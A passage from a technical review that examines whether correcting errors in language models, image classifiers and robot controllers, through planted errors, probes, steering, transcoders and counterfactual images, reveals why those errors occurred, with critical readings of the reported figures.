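Most of these experiments plant errors, and models handle planted errors very differently from their own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models on multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They trained each model on solutions containing wrong steps, each followed by a line admitting the mistake and then the right step. They then tested the model on new planted errors and on natural errors made by an otherwise identical model trained only on correct solutions.

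The table compares their results with those of Phan and colleagues. The figures for the R1 model show how often it recovered silently. For planted errors, they are a share of all runs, and for natural errors, they are a share of the runs with wrong reasoning.

| Test | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: Qwen2.5 recognises a Sudoku error | 94% | 8% |
| Wu and colleagues: Gemma 3 recognises a multiplication error | 83% | 20% |
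| Wu and colleagues: Qwen2.5 corrects a multiplication error | 99% | 40% |
| Phan and colleagues: the smallest R1 model answers a GSM8K problem correctly after wrong reasoning | 55% | 11% |

For each of 100 natural multiplication errors, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 candidate errors, and in at least 95% of cases one candidate matched the natural error exactly, so the planted errors were not obviously artificial. Even so, the same wrong line is apparently easier to recognise when an experimenter has planted it.

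Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors depend on their context in a way that planted ones don't. This could be because experimenters usually plant errors in calculations the model can do, so it gets the right result when it redoes them. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation went wrong, and redoing that calculation is likely to go wrong in the same way. Qwen2.5 wrote the original mistake again in about a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural multiplication error.

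A corrected step written by another model may be worded unlike anything the primary model would write, and the unfamiliar wording could change what comes next. This makes it harder to tell from a rerun whether fixing the error changed the answer. Tyen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having PaLM 2 write the replacement step in its own reasoning. Researchers could also rewrite the step in the second model's style but keep the error. If the answer still changes, the wording is at least partly responsible.

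Even a natural edit tests only how the answer depends on the text. If changing the 6 to a 7 reliably changes $20 to $18, the model was using the written sum. The rerun doesn't show why the model wrote 6. It may have added 3 and 4 wrongly, misread a number in the question, or copied a figure from a similar problem in its training data. In each case the model would write the same line, and the same edit would correct the answer. If the answer stays at $20, the model is reaching it in a way that this step doesn't show, and correcting the rest of the text may not show it either.

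## Does correcting a language model's internal activations show why it erred?

A language model computes each line of its written reasoning from its activations, so researchers have also tried to detect and correct errors in the activations. If changing one small part of the computation makes the next step correct, that part is an obvious candidate for the cause of the error.

Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in several of these experiments, holds 4,096 numbers for each token and updates them in 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's numbers separately. Below, h stands for the numbers for one token at one layer.

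### Reading and changing activations

A probe reads the activations and changes nothing. It computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ:

p(error) = σ(w·h + b)

The weights w define a direction, and the further h lies along it, the more likely the probe considers an error.

*Steering* adds a direction v to the activations while the model is writing, with strength β:

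h′ = h + βv

The direction may be a probe's weights or the difference between the model's average activations when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers have used steering to control whether a model refuses requests.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another:

h′ = (1 − α)·h_wrong + α·h_right

With α = 1 the copy replaces the original completely, and with a smaller α the result is a blend.

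A *transcoder* is a small network trained to imitate one MLP in a form that people can read. It turns the MLP's input x into a long list of *features*, nearly all of them zero, and computes the output from those:

a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), output = W₂a + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it. They can then raise a single feature, such as one for multiplication, or set it to zero, which is a much narrower change than patching a whole layer.

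### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to look for signs of error in the computation behind each reasoning step. They had Llama 3.1 8B work through true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems, and labelled each step right or wrong. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. For the expressions, they kept a label only if a larger language model and a program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone.

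Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Replace every MLP in the model with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
2. At the last token of a step, trace the model's prediction back to the features and input tokens that contributed most to it. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose connections record how strongly each part influenced the next.
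3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

The table reports results as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

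| Tested on | Best rival method | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on all three | CRV trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.652 | 0.616 (arithmetic), 0.458 (GSM8K) |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.696 (true-or-false), 0.551 (GSM8K) |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.444 (true-or-false), 0.570 (arithmetic) |

CRV clearly outperforms the other methods on the task it was trained on. But errors are so rare that even on arithmetic it would raise many false alarms. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of those errors, CRV would also flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues don't propose it for everyday use, because building a graph for every step takes a great deal of computation.

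CRV performs much worse on tasks it wasn't trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. But the classifier may instead have learned which steps are likely to go wrong in each task. A long calculation, for example, might activate more features whether or not the model gets it right.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own comparisons makes this more plausible. They built each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged. AUROC was still 0.860 on arithmetic. On GSM8K it was 0.703, the same as with the finished step, so using the computation at the end of the step did not improve CRV's error detection there. The earlier graph may reflect a plan that is already wrong, as they suggest, or just the difficulty of the upcoming step.

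The numbers describing how the features connect also contributed least to the arithmetic result. Removing them lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those describing how active and influential the features were lowered it to 0.883.

### Two repaired sums

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct errors by changing single features. In the first example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the last 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. In the graph, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They set it to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake. The model then added 14 and 7, multiplied the result by 7 and got the right answer, 147.

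The second example was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly computed 41 inside the brackets, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers increased the activation of a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

These two are the only repairs in the paper. Zhao and colleagues call them a proof of concept, and don't report how they chose the examples, how many other repairs they tried or how many failed. They also don't report whether changing an unrelated feature by a similar amount had the same effect. Without that comparison, the repairs may have worked partly because almost any change at the right moment could alter the model's output.

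The first feature is in the last layer, which also limits what the repair can explain. The model chooses a word right after this layer, so a multiplication feature there may do little more than make the word "Multiply" more likely. Setting the feature to zero could then have much the same effect as forbidding that word, and the reason the model was about to multiply too early would lie in an earlier layer. Zhao and colleagues could test this by blocking the word "Multiply" at that point without changing the activations.

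### Why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause

Suppose the model chooses between "Multiply", with a score of 5, and "Add", with a score of 4. The multiplication feature has its usual value and supplies 3 of the 5 points. A feature for brackets normally gives "Add" another 2 points, but this time it stays at zero, which causes the error. Setting the multiplication feature to zero leaves "Multiply" with 2 points, so the model writes "Add" and gets the right answer, even though the fault was in the bracket feature.

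A repair therefore shows that a change is enough to correct the answer, but not that the model erred because the change was missing. In the second sum, strengthening the multiplication feature produced −41, but the model could also have reached −41 by putting a minus sign in front of 41, without multiplying. The feature may normally be weak in solutions that take this route.

Producing the error as well as removing it would be better evidence. If the feature makes the model multiply too early, then raising the feature in similar sums that the model gets right should produce the same error. It would also help to know how active the feature usually is at that point in correct solutions.

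### Adding and removing features

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, ran this kind of two-way test, although on a habit of writing instead of on errors. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. In each layer, they trained a transcoder T to make up the difference between the two models' MLPs:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

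This method applies residual correction inside a network, using a better model's activations as the target instead of the true answer. Hu and colleagues call these transcoders *adapters*. They tested the adapters in a hybrid that combined the base model's MLPs with the reasoning model's attention heads and other parts, so they first checked that the reasoning model's parts weren't responsible for the improvement. Without adapters, the hybrid behaved much like the base model. With them, it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from the extra training.

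Hu and colleagues traced writing "Wait" and reconsidering to 5,623 of about 229,000 features. Some of these promote hesitation words, and others respond to the formatting of the prompt. Removing these 5,623 features from the adapters cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Adding only these features to the hybrid raised it from almost zero to 8.2. Changing random features had smaller effects, even when 50,000 were changed. This is much better evidence for what causes a behaviour than two repaired sums, because removing the features reduced the behaviour, adding them increased it, and the effects were compared with those of random features.

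In one case, the model wrote "Wait" straight after reaching the right answer, 70. The attribution graph contained no meaningful contribution from the 70 and no adapter features that check an answer, so it gives no evidence that the model had noticed a problem, though a reader would probably assume it had. The graph covers only what the adapters add, so the base model's own parts could still have done some checking.

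Removing the hesitation features cut response length by more than half and left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. The base model's extra errors on those three therefore probably don't come from a lack of hesitation. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth benchmark, a set of difficult competition problems.

The source of the improvement is less clear. A language model sorted a sample of the features by the text that activates them. It classed 37% as related to subjects such as maths, science and code, and only 8.6% as related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement may come from knowledge of the subject. But they acknowledge that the count is a rough guide, and it doesn't show how much each kind of feature adds to accuracy. To explain a particular error, they would have to find which features change the base model's wrong answer into the right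 one, then test those in both directions too.

### Errors that a probe can detect

Probes take far less compute than transcoders, and some detect errors very well. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of complete solutions to 100 competition maths problems, to predict whether the final answer was wrong. On 200 other problems, the probes' AUROC was 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.737 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

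In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7. When asked, it rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated a 93% chance of an error. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 across all wrong solutions and 4.87 across correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect errors internally but don't express them. Their evidence is that a probe on the activations at the end of the first step reached 0.787, while a classifier that counted words in that step's text reached only 0.590. But the activations also depend on the question, which the word-count classifier didn't see, so a probe that only recognised hard questions would show the same advantage.

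They checked for this by having the model solve each of 50 problems five times. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The probe's average score was 0.481 for the wrong ones and 0.278 for the right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The probe therefore detects something about the particular solution, but much less than the 0.956 suggests. For the reasoning model they tested, the right solutions scored slightly higher than the wrong ones, though only 14 problems had both kinds.

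### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of turning this signal into better answers. The table shows the accuracy of the two Qwen models.

| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the error direction, at five strengths | 53% before, 47% to 56% after | 60% before, 60% to 64% after |
| Let the probe choose among 12 solutions | 62%, against 56% for a random choice | 70%, against 72% for a random choice |
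| Ask the model to revise only the answers that are wrong | 60% before, 61% after | 70% before, 71% after |
| Blend in half of the activations from a correct solution | 65% before, 0% after | 33% before, 7% after |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it reflects how well the computation is going but doesn't influence it. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that these particular attempts don't help much.

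Two of the attempts don't change the activations, so they can't show whether the signal affects what the model writes. One uses the probe to choose among finished solutions, which tests whether it can tell good solutions to the same problem from bad ones. The probe did this poorly, as the comparison within problems suggested it would, and a simple majority vote did better, scoring 75% for both models. The other asks the model for a revision, which tests whether it can improve its answer when asked.

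The steering formula has a different problem. With ŵ for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they computed

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Setting α to 1 removes the part of the activations that lies along the error direction. A larger α reverses the sign of that part. For example, α = 8 turns 3 into −21, and turns −3, which already pointed away from error, into +21. At high strengths the method therefore pushes some activations towards error, which could cancel out any benefit to the rest when results are averaged.

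Patching activations between two different solutions disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to the error signal. Researchers usually patch between almost identical texts, so that the same position has the same role in both. Two solutions to a maths problem may use different words and numbers, so the fiftieth token of one may be unrelated to the fiftieth token of the other. Replacing the activations completely did less harm than blending the two sets equally, though it reduced the 3B model's accuracy to 35% and left the 7B model's at 33%. Blending probably did the most damage because the average of two unrelated states matches neither solution.

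In the same experiment, Yuan and colleagues also subtracted the error direction, and the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. They don't give the number of problems, but every figure for that model fits a total of 15, so correct answers would have risen from five to seven. The figures for the 3B model fit 23 problems and show no improvement. Two extra correct answers could easily be luck, so this is hardly evidence that the signal is causal, though samples this small can't rule out a useful effect.

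### Why one probe fails and another succeeds

Zhao and colleagues also tested linear probes for comparison with CRV. The probes did barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.529, 0.542 and 0.559 on the three tasks. It seems odd that probes detected errors so well in one paper and so badly in the other.

The most important difference is probably what the probes had to predict. Yuan and colleagues' probes predicted whether a whole solution would be wrong, so recognising hard problems helped. Zhao and colleagues' probes predicted whether a single step was wrong, and the correct steps often came from the same solutions as the wrong ones.

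Unfinished solutions may have made the first task easier still. Yuan and colleagues report a 512-token limit on the written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B got only 33% of the training problems right, compared with 53% for the 3B model, which would make sense if the larger model wrote longer solutions and often hit the limit. A solution cut off mid-sentence has no final answer and would count as wrong, and a probe on its last token could easily detect the cutoff. The probe for the 72B model had the highest AUROC, 0.977. The 3B model's probe needed only 20 problems to reach 0.956 in cross-validation, which also suggests a simple signal. The length limit can't be the whole explanation, however, because the first step alone gave a fairly good prediction.

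The probes also read different activations. Yuan and colleagues used the last token, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over all tokens in a step. Averaging could hide a signal that appears at only one token, such as the signal *Physics of Language Models* found just after a model names the next quantity. But Zhao and colleagues also tried using only the last token, and the results were slightly worse.

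They chose the layer for each probe on a small set of examples. For the true-or-false expressions and GSM8K, they chose layer 0, which holds the numbers for each token before the model has processed any context. The average of those numbers records little more than which tokens the step contains, so these two probes hardly tested whether the model's computation contains information about errors.

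Errors were also scarce. They made up 0.2% of the true-or-false steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the GSM8K steps, whereas about half of Yuan and colleagues' solutions were wrong. The share of errors doesn't affect AUROC directly, but a low share leaves fewer errors to learn from and makes the choice of layer less reliable. Running both kinds of probe on the same solutions, with the same labels, would show which of these differences matters most.

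### When an error signal affects answers but can't correct them

Steering can fail even when the signal influences the model. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, with ten solutions per question. The study focused on wrong answers to questions that the model got right at least six times out of ten. A probe distinguished these from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind.

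Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and accuracy hardly changed. A programming mistake probably wasn't the reason, because the same code did change how often the model refused requests. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, which suggests that the direction has some role in the computation.

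Liu attributes steering's failure to improve answers to overlap. About 88% of the direction matched the general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The direction seems to include things the model needs in order to answer at all. A failure to improve answers by steering is therefore poor evidence that a signal isn't causal.

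Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested steering on a 3-million-parameter model, which is small enough to search thoroughly. They trained it on number puzzles, such as making 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The model might multiply 6 by 75, write a marker for going back, then multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. After each move, a program can determine whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact.

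Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of a solution. Nwadike and colleagues steered the model with the probes' weights, with the difference between average activations, and with vectors they had trained directly to make a correct answer more likely. None of these consistently improved the model's reasoning. The trained vectors make this a stronger test than Liu's because their training used the correct answers, so a probe that picked up a mere correlation can't explain their failure.

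But this kind of steering adds the same vector in every puzzle, and the right move depends on the puzzle's numbers. Knowing that the current path is wrong still leaves many others to choose from. Refusal is different because the model has only two options, so pushing it away from one pushes it towards the other. The same may be true of Zhao and colleagues' first sum, where the model had to choose between adding and multiplying.

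### Sudoku cells that go wrong again

Even knowing where all the errors are may not be enough to correct them. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion language model on worked solutions to 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Such a model starts with a page of blanks and fills them in over many steps, using everything already on the page, rather than writing from left to right. They tested it on 190 puzzles that each had exactly one solution, so the correct digit for every cell was known.

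A probe separated wrong cells from right ones with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's confidence. Differences in puzzle difficulty can't account for this result, because a similar detector averaged 0.817 when tested within each puzzle, while confidence was no better than guessing.

Oh and colleagues then blanked out one wrong cell at a time and let the model fill it in again. The model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 87%. In 77 failed puzzles, they also used the true solutions to blank out exactly the wrong cells, but the model then solved only 6. When they also erased some of the reasoning just before the first of those errors and everything after it, the model solved at most 13.

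Oh and colleagues conclude that the rest of the text makes the mistake persist. That seems right for the extra puzzles the model solved when they erased more of its reasoning. But 62 of the 77 puzzles remained unsolved even when they chose the best amount to erase for each one. In those, the error may have started earlier, or the model may not have been able to solve the puzzle.

They had more success with a method that doesn't look for a cause. They trained a second model, DiVR, to predict from a partly written solution whether the final answer will be right. If a right answer looks unlikely after a block of 32 tokens, the primary model writes four alternatives to the whole block, and DiVR keeps the most promising version. On GSM8K this raised accuracy from 68.7% to 78.8%, correcting 154 wrong answers but making 20 right ones wrong. The same procedure reached only 72.2% when it used the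 primary model's own confidence instead of DiVR.

In 114 of the 154 corrected answers, the first change was in the first block. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that the first block often settles how the model interprets the problem. But a new first block also leads to new text in every later block, so the error may have started later, as with the restarts that Tyen and colleagues tried.

### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

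Research on how language models store facts had already distinguished where a repair works from where the cause lies. *Causal tracing*, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to locate a fact inside a model. Researchers give the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", scramble the activations for "Eiffel Tower", and restore the originals one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back "Paris", that layer seems to carry the fact. The natural next step is to change that layer's weights so that the model gives a different city.

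Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better in the layers that causal tracing picks out, and found that they hardly do. After accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing result explains at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success. Editing five layers instead of one made little difference. The relationship was strongest in a task that used the same scrambled input as the tracing, but it was weak even there.

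If edits succeed about as well in places where tracing finds little, a successful edit isn't evidence that researchers had located the fact. This weakens the contrast that Yuan and colleagues draw between facts, which they argue researchers can locate and then edit, and error signals, which they argue researchers can read but not use. By the same reasoning, setting a multiplication feature to zero can correct a sum even if the error didn't start in that feature.

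Later work that Liu reviews found similar gaps elsewhere. In a study of medical triage, probes detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four methods of changing the activations failed to make use of that information. A comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models found that asking for a behaviour in the prompt worked better than any steering method. One study found the reverse of the usual gap, where steering worked along directions from which probes could read nothing.

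## Do these methods find the cause when it is known, and do they help people?

In most experiments with correctors, nobody knows for certain why the primary model erred, so nobody can check an explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a defect in the data, the model or the input, because they then know the cause and can count how often a method finds it. Mojgani and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they repaired faulty equations, but their primary model was one that people can read.

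### Checking that the model learned the defect

A model doesn't always pick up a defect that researchers plant in its training data. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) recommend checking whether it has. They took sentences from film reviews, deleted every negative one that contained the word "movie", and trained a language model on the rest. The model correctly classified only 47.5% of ordinary test sentences containing "movie", no better than chance. It had evidently learned to treat the word as a sign of praise.

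In an earlier experiment of this sort, other researchers inserted the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones. That made the sentences ungrammatical, so a reader could notice the inserted words without any explanation. Deleting whole sentences avoids this problem but affects fewer than 3.3% of cases. Someone who reads the explanations for 20 random sentences has at best an even chance of seeing one that could reveal the defect. Idahl and colleagues object that many studies show people only the affected cases, which can make explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

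Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. For example, language models have corrected planted mistakes much more often than their own. A method that finds a planted cause may therefore still miss natural ones, although failing to find a planted cause does reveal a weakness in the method.

### Six known faults in an image

Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, tested input correction on images with planted faults. They wanted to explain why a classifier is unreliable on a particular image, and used two classifiers, one for types of terrain in a simulated lunar landscape and one for seven German speed limit signs. They measured reliability with a *competency* score, which estimates the chance that the classifier's answer is right by multiplying its confidence by the probability that the image resembles the training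 data. That probability is based on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the image, because an image it reconstructs badly is probably unfamiliar.

There were 600 low-scoring images for each dataset, 100 for each of six causes. For five of the causes, the images were made by taking high-scoring images and changing their brightness, contrast or saturation, adding random noise, or pixelating them. The sixth cause, called "spatial", is an object that was absent from the classifier's training data, such as an astronaut on the moon or a 20 km/h sign.

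They then tried five ways of making a similar image with a high score. Image gradient descent adjusts the pixels to minimise

−ρ(x′) + γ·d(x, x′)

where ρ is the competency score, d measures how different the two images look, and γ sets how much that difference counts. Feature gradient descent also adjusts the pixels, but it tries to preserve the classifier's internal features instead of the image's appearance.

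The other three methods use pictures produced by the autoencoder. Reconstruction redraws the image. Latent gradient descent adjusts the image's code until the redrawn picture scores well. Latent nearest neighbours finds the familiar image with the most similar code and redraws it.

| Method | Success, lunar | Success, signs | Visible change, signs | Distance from real images, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
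| None (spoiled images) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 29.79 |
| Image gradient descent | 80.0% | 98.3% | 0.01 | 83.64 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.3% | 95.8% | 0.02 | 80.11 |
| Reconstruction | 88.7% | 74.7% | 0.49 | 8.65 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98.3% | 100% | 0.47 | 8.48 |
| Latent nearest neighbours | 99.5% | 91.3% | 0.53 | 9.18 |

Image gradient descent succeeded on 98% of the signs with tiny changes, but its images were less realistic than the spoiled ones. Pohland and Tomlin note that both pixel methods sometimes leave strange artefacts and generally don't address the true cause. An overexposed sign could stay overexposed and still get a high score. Because the researchers knew the cause, this is unusually direct evidence that a correction can succeed without addressing it. However, they judged this from examples and didn't count how often each method removed the fault.

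The autoencoder's images look realistic and often undo the fault. The astronaut disappears, the noise clears, and a familiar digit replaces the 2 in the 20 km/h sign. But part of this success comes from the setup. The same autoencoder generates the corrected image and helps to score it, and its own images should be easy for it to reconstruct. It was also trained only on normal images, so it tends to produce something normal whatever the fault is. Reconstruction and latent nearest neighbours don't use the classifier when they produce an image, so they can remove the planted cause without any information about the model whose unreliability they are supposed to explain.

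### Naming the fault

Pohland and Tomlin used LLaMA 3.2, a language model that also accepts images, to test whether the corrected images help explain low scores. They described the training images and the competency score to it, gave it a spoiled image, either alone or with a corrected version from one of the three autoencoder methods, and asked why the spoiled image's score was low. They then checked each answer by hand against the true cause. The ranges below cover the three methods.

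| True cause | Lunar, without correction | Lunar, with correction | Signs, without correction | Signs, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 18.8% | 34.7–37.2% | 19.0% | 29.2–30.8% |

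Corrected images raised the average accuracy of the explanations from about a fifth to about a third, but most of that gain came from one cause, noise. Pohland and Tomlin conclude that corrected images greatly improve the explanations, but for the other five causes together, accuracy rose from 20.8% to between 21% and 23% on the signs and from 21.4% to between 27% and 28.4% on the lunar images. LLaMA named pixelation less often when it had a corrected image.

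The high starting figure for pixelation is also suspicious, because pixelation may have been LLaMA's default answer. A model that gave that answer for every image would average 16.7%, and LLaMA averaged about 19%. The accuracy figures don't show how often LLaMA answered pixelation when something else was wrong. Noise may have become another default once LLaMA had a corrected image to compare, because autoencoders tend to produce smooth images and most originals might look noisy beside them. Pohland and Tomlin also found that LLaMA's answers often included things that were made up and sometimes got the reason backwards.

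The three kinds of corrected image helped about equally. Latent gradient descent uses the competency score, and therefore the classifier, to choose its correction. If corrections helped by revealing something about the classifier, latent gradient descent should have beaten plain reconstruction. It did slightly better on the lunar images (35.8% against 34.7%) and slightly worse on the signs (29.8% against 30.8%). A corrected image more likely helps by showing what a normal image looks like, which makes it easier to see what is odd about the spoiled one.

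After the researchers trained LLaMA further on a few thousand images with correct explanations, it named the cause 98.2% of the time on the lunar images and 99.8% on the signs, without being shown a corrected image. Adding a corrected image made almost no difference on the signs and lowered accuracy on the lunar images by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. LLaMA had presumably learned to recognise the six faults from the original image alone. Knowing that a camera is overexposed may well be useful to an engineer, but overexposure is a fault in the input, and naming it doesn't explain why this classifier performs badly on bright images.

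### Planted shortcuts

Researchers began planting defects to test attribution methods several years earlier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals at 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

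They compared 15 kinds of heatmap with an ideal one that gives all the weight to the background. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against another standard, but the researchers built that standard partly from a heatmap of the background without the animal, which makes agreement easier. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the background test and got results consistent with a separate set of faithfulness tests.

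Heatmaps were much less useful for other defects. When Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the heatmaps for those images looked much the same as heatmaps from a network trained with the right labels. Some kinds of heatmap didn't depend on the weights in the network's higher layers, so they couldn't reveal that those weights had been reset.

The researchers knew about the sky and the bamboo, but an engineer usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added three cues to X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue only if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the model's answers to the cue's class.

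Someone who already suspected that a model relied on the tag or the stripes could confirm it by looking at heatmaps for images that contained them. Heatmaps worked less well for the blur. When the researchers compared explanations only for images without the cue, as an engineer who didn't suspect a problem might, none of the methods reliably separated the defective models from the normal ones. Heatmaps also raised false alarms, appearing to show that models relied on a cue they ignored.

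A corrector would have trouble with these shortcuts for a different reason. If every bird has sky behind it, the network's answers are right, and the corrector has few errors to learn from. It would need examples where the shortcut fails, such as birds in front of bamboo.

Researchers could use such examples to test Biparva and colleagues' suggestion that a Tutor might expose bias. They could plant a hospital tag, train a Tutor, and see whether it learns to erase the tag. They could then train another Tutor for a classifier that ignores the tag. If the second Tutor also erased the tag, that would be a false alarm.

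### Planted blind spots

Slice discovery, which groups a model's errors, has its own tests with planted errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures and trains a network to detect whether each one contains a square. The pictures vary in features such as background and object colour, and researchers make the network fail on chosen combinations of these features. They can then count how many of these blind spots a method finds and how many of its discoveries are false.

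The number and specificity of the blind spots affected the results. A single blind spot is easier to find than several, so a test with only one can overstate a method's performance. Similar trends appeared in ordinary photographs. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reused SpotCheck to compare two discovery methods. These tests measure only how well a method locates the failures.

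### Robots with one fault at a time

In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted causes of failure in a robot's actions. They started with successful runs in a simulator, copied the state just before one step of the task, changed a single factor and replayed that step. The seven possible factors include where the robot stops, how it approaches the object, when the gripper closes, which object of the right kind it acts on, and whether it skips an earlier step, such as opening a drawer. They kept only failures that someone could recognise from the images and the record of the robot's actions.

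They then asked models whether the step had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. RynnBrain is an open model for robots, and its last row shows its results after training on failures of the same seven kinds from other runs.

| Model | Judged success or failure correctly, navigation | Named the cause, navigation | Judged success or failure correctly, manipulation | Named the cause, manipulation |
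|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 39.8% | 57.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.5% | 29.2% | 54.6% | 33.2% |
| RynnBrain-8B | 23.6% | 13.6% | 31.9% | 18.7% |
| RynnBrain-8B, trained | 79.6% | 58.2% | 81.2% | 54.6% |

Every model judged the outcome more accurately than it named the cause. But judging the outcome is a yes-or-no question, and always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. The general models therefore showed little ability to detect failure, and their lower scores for causes come from a much harder question.

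In the same test, the trained model's detailed recovery plans for navigation were right 71.6% of the time, but it named the cause only 58.2% of the time. If both figures are shares of the same cases, at least 13% of the cases had a correct plan and a wrong cause. GPT-5.5 chose the right next step in 72.7% of navigation cases but named the cause in only 39.8%. Some of these next steps are easy to choose, because repeating the failed step is often right whatever went wrong.

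Knowing the cause of a failure helps, though perhaps not very much. When Pan and colleagues told three general models why a household task had failed, the share of tasks the models completed rose from 20–22% to 24–28%. In ten simulated conditions where GPT-5.5 wrote the robot's program, success averaged 65.2% when GPT-5.5 diagnosed its own failures and 68.9% when the trained model diagnosed them.

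The planted causes also limit what the experiment can show about the robot's controller. The correct answer for a bad grasp is a description, such as the gripper closing above the object. In a natural failure, that description would not explain why the controller put the gripper there.

### Asking people to find the defect

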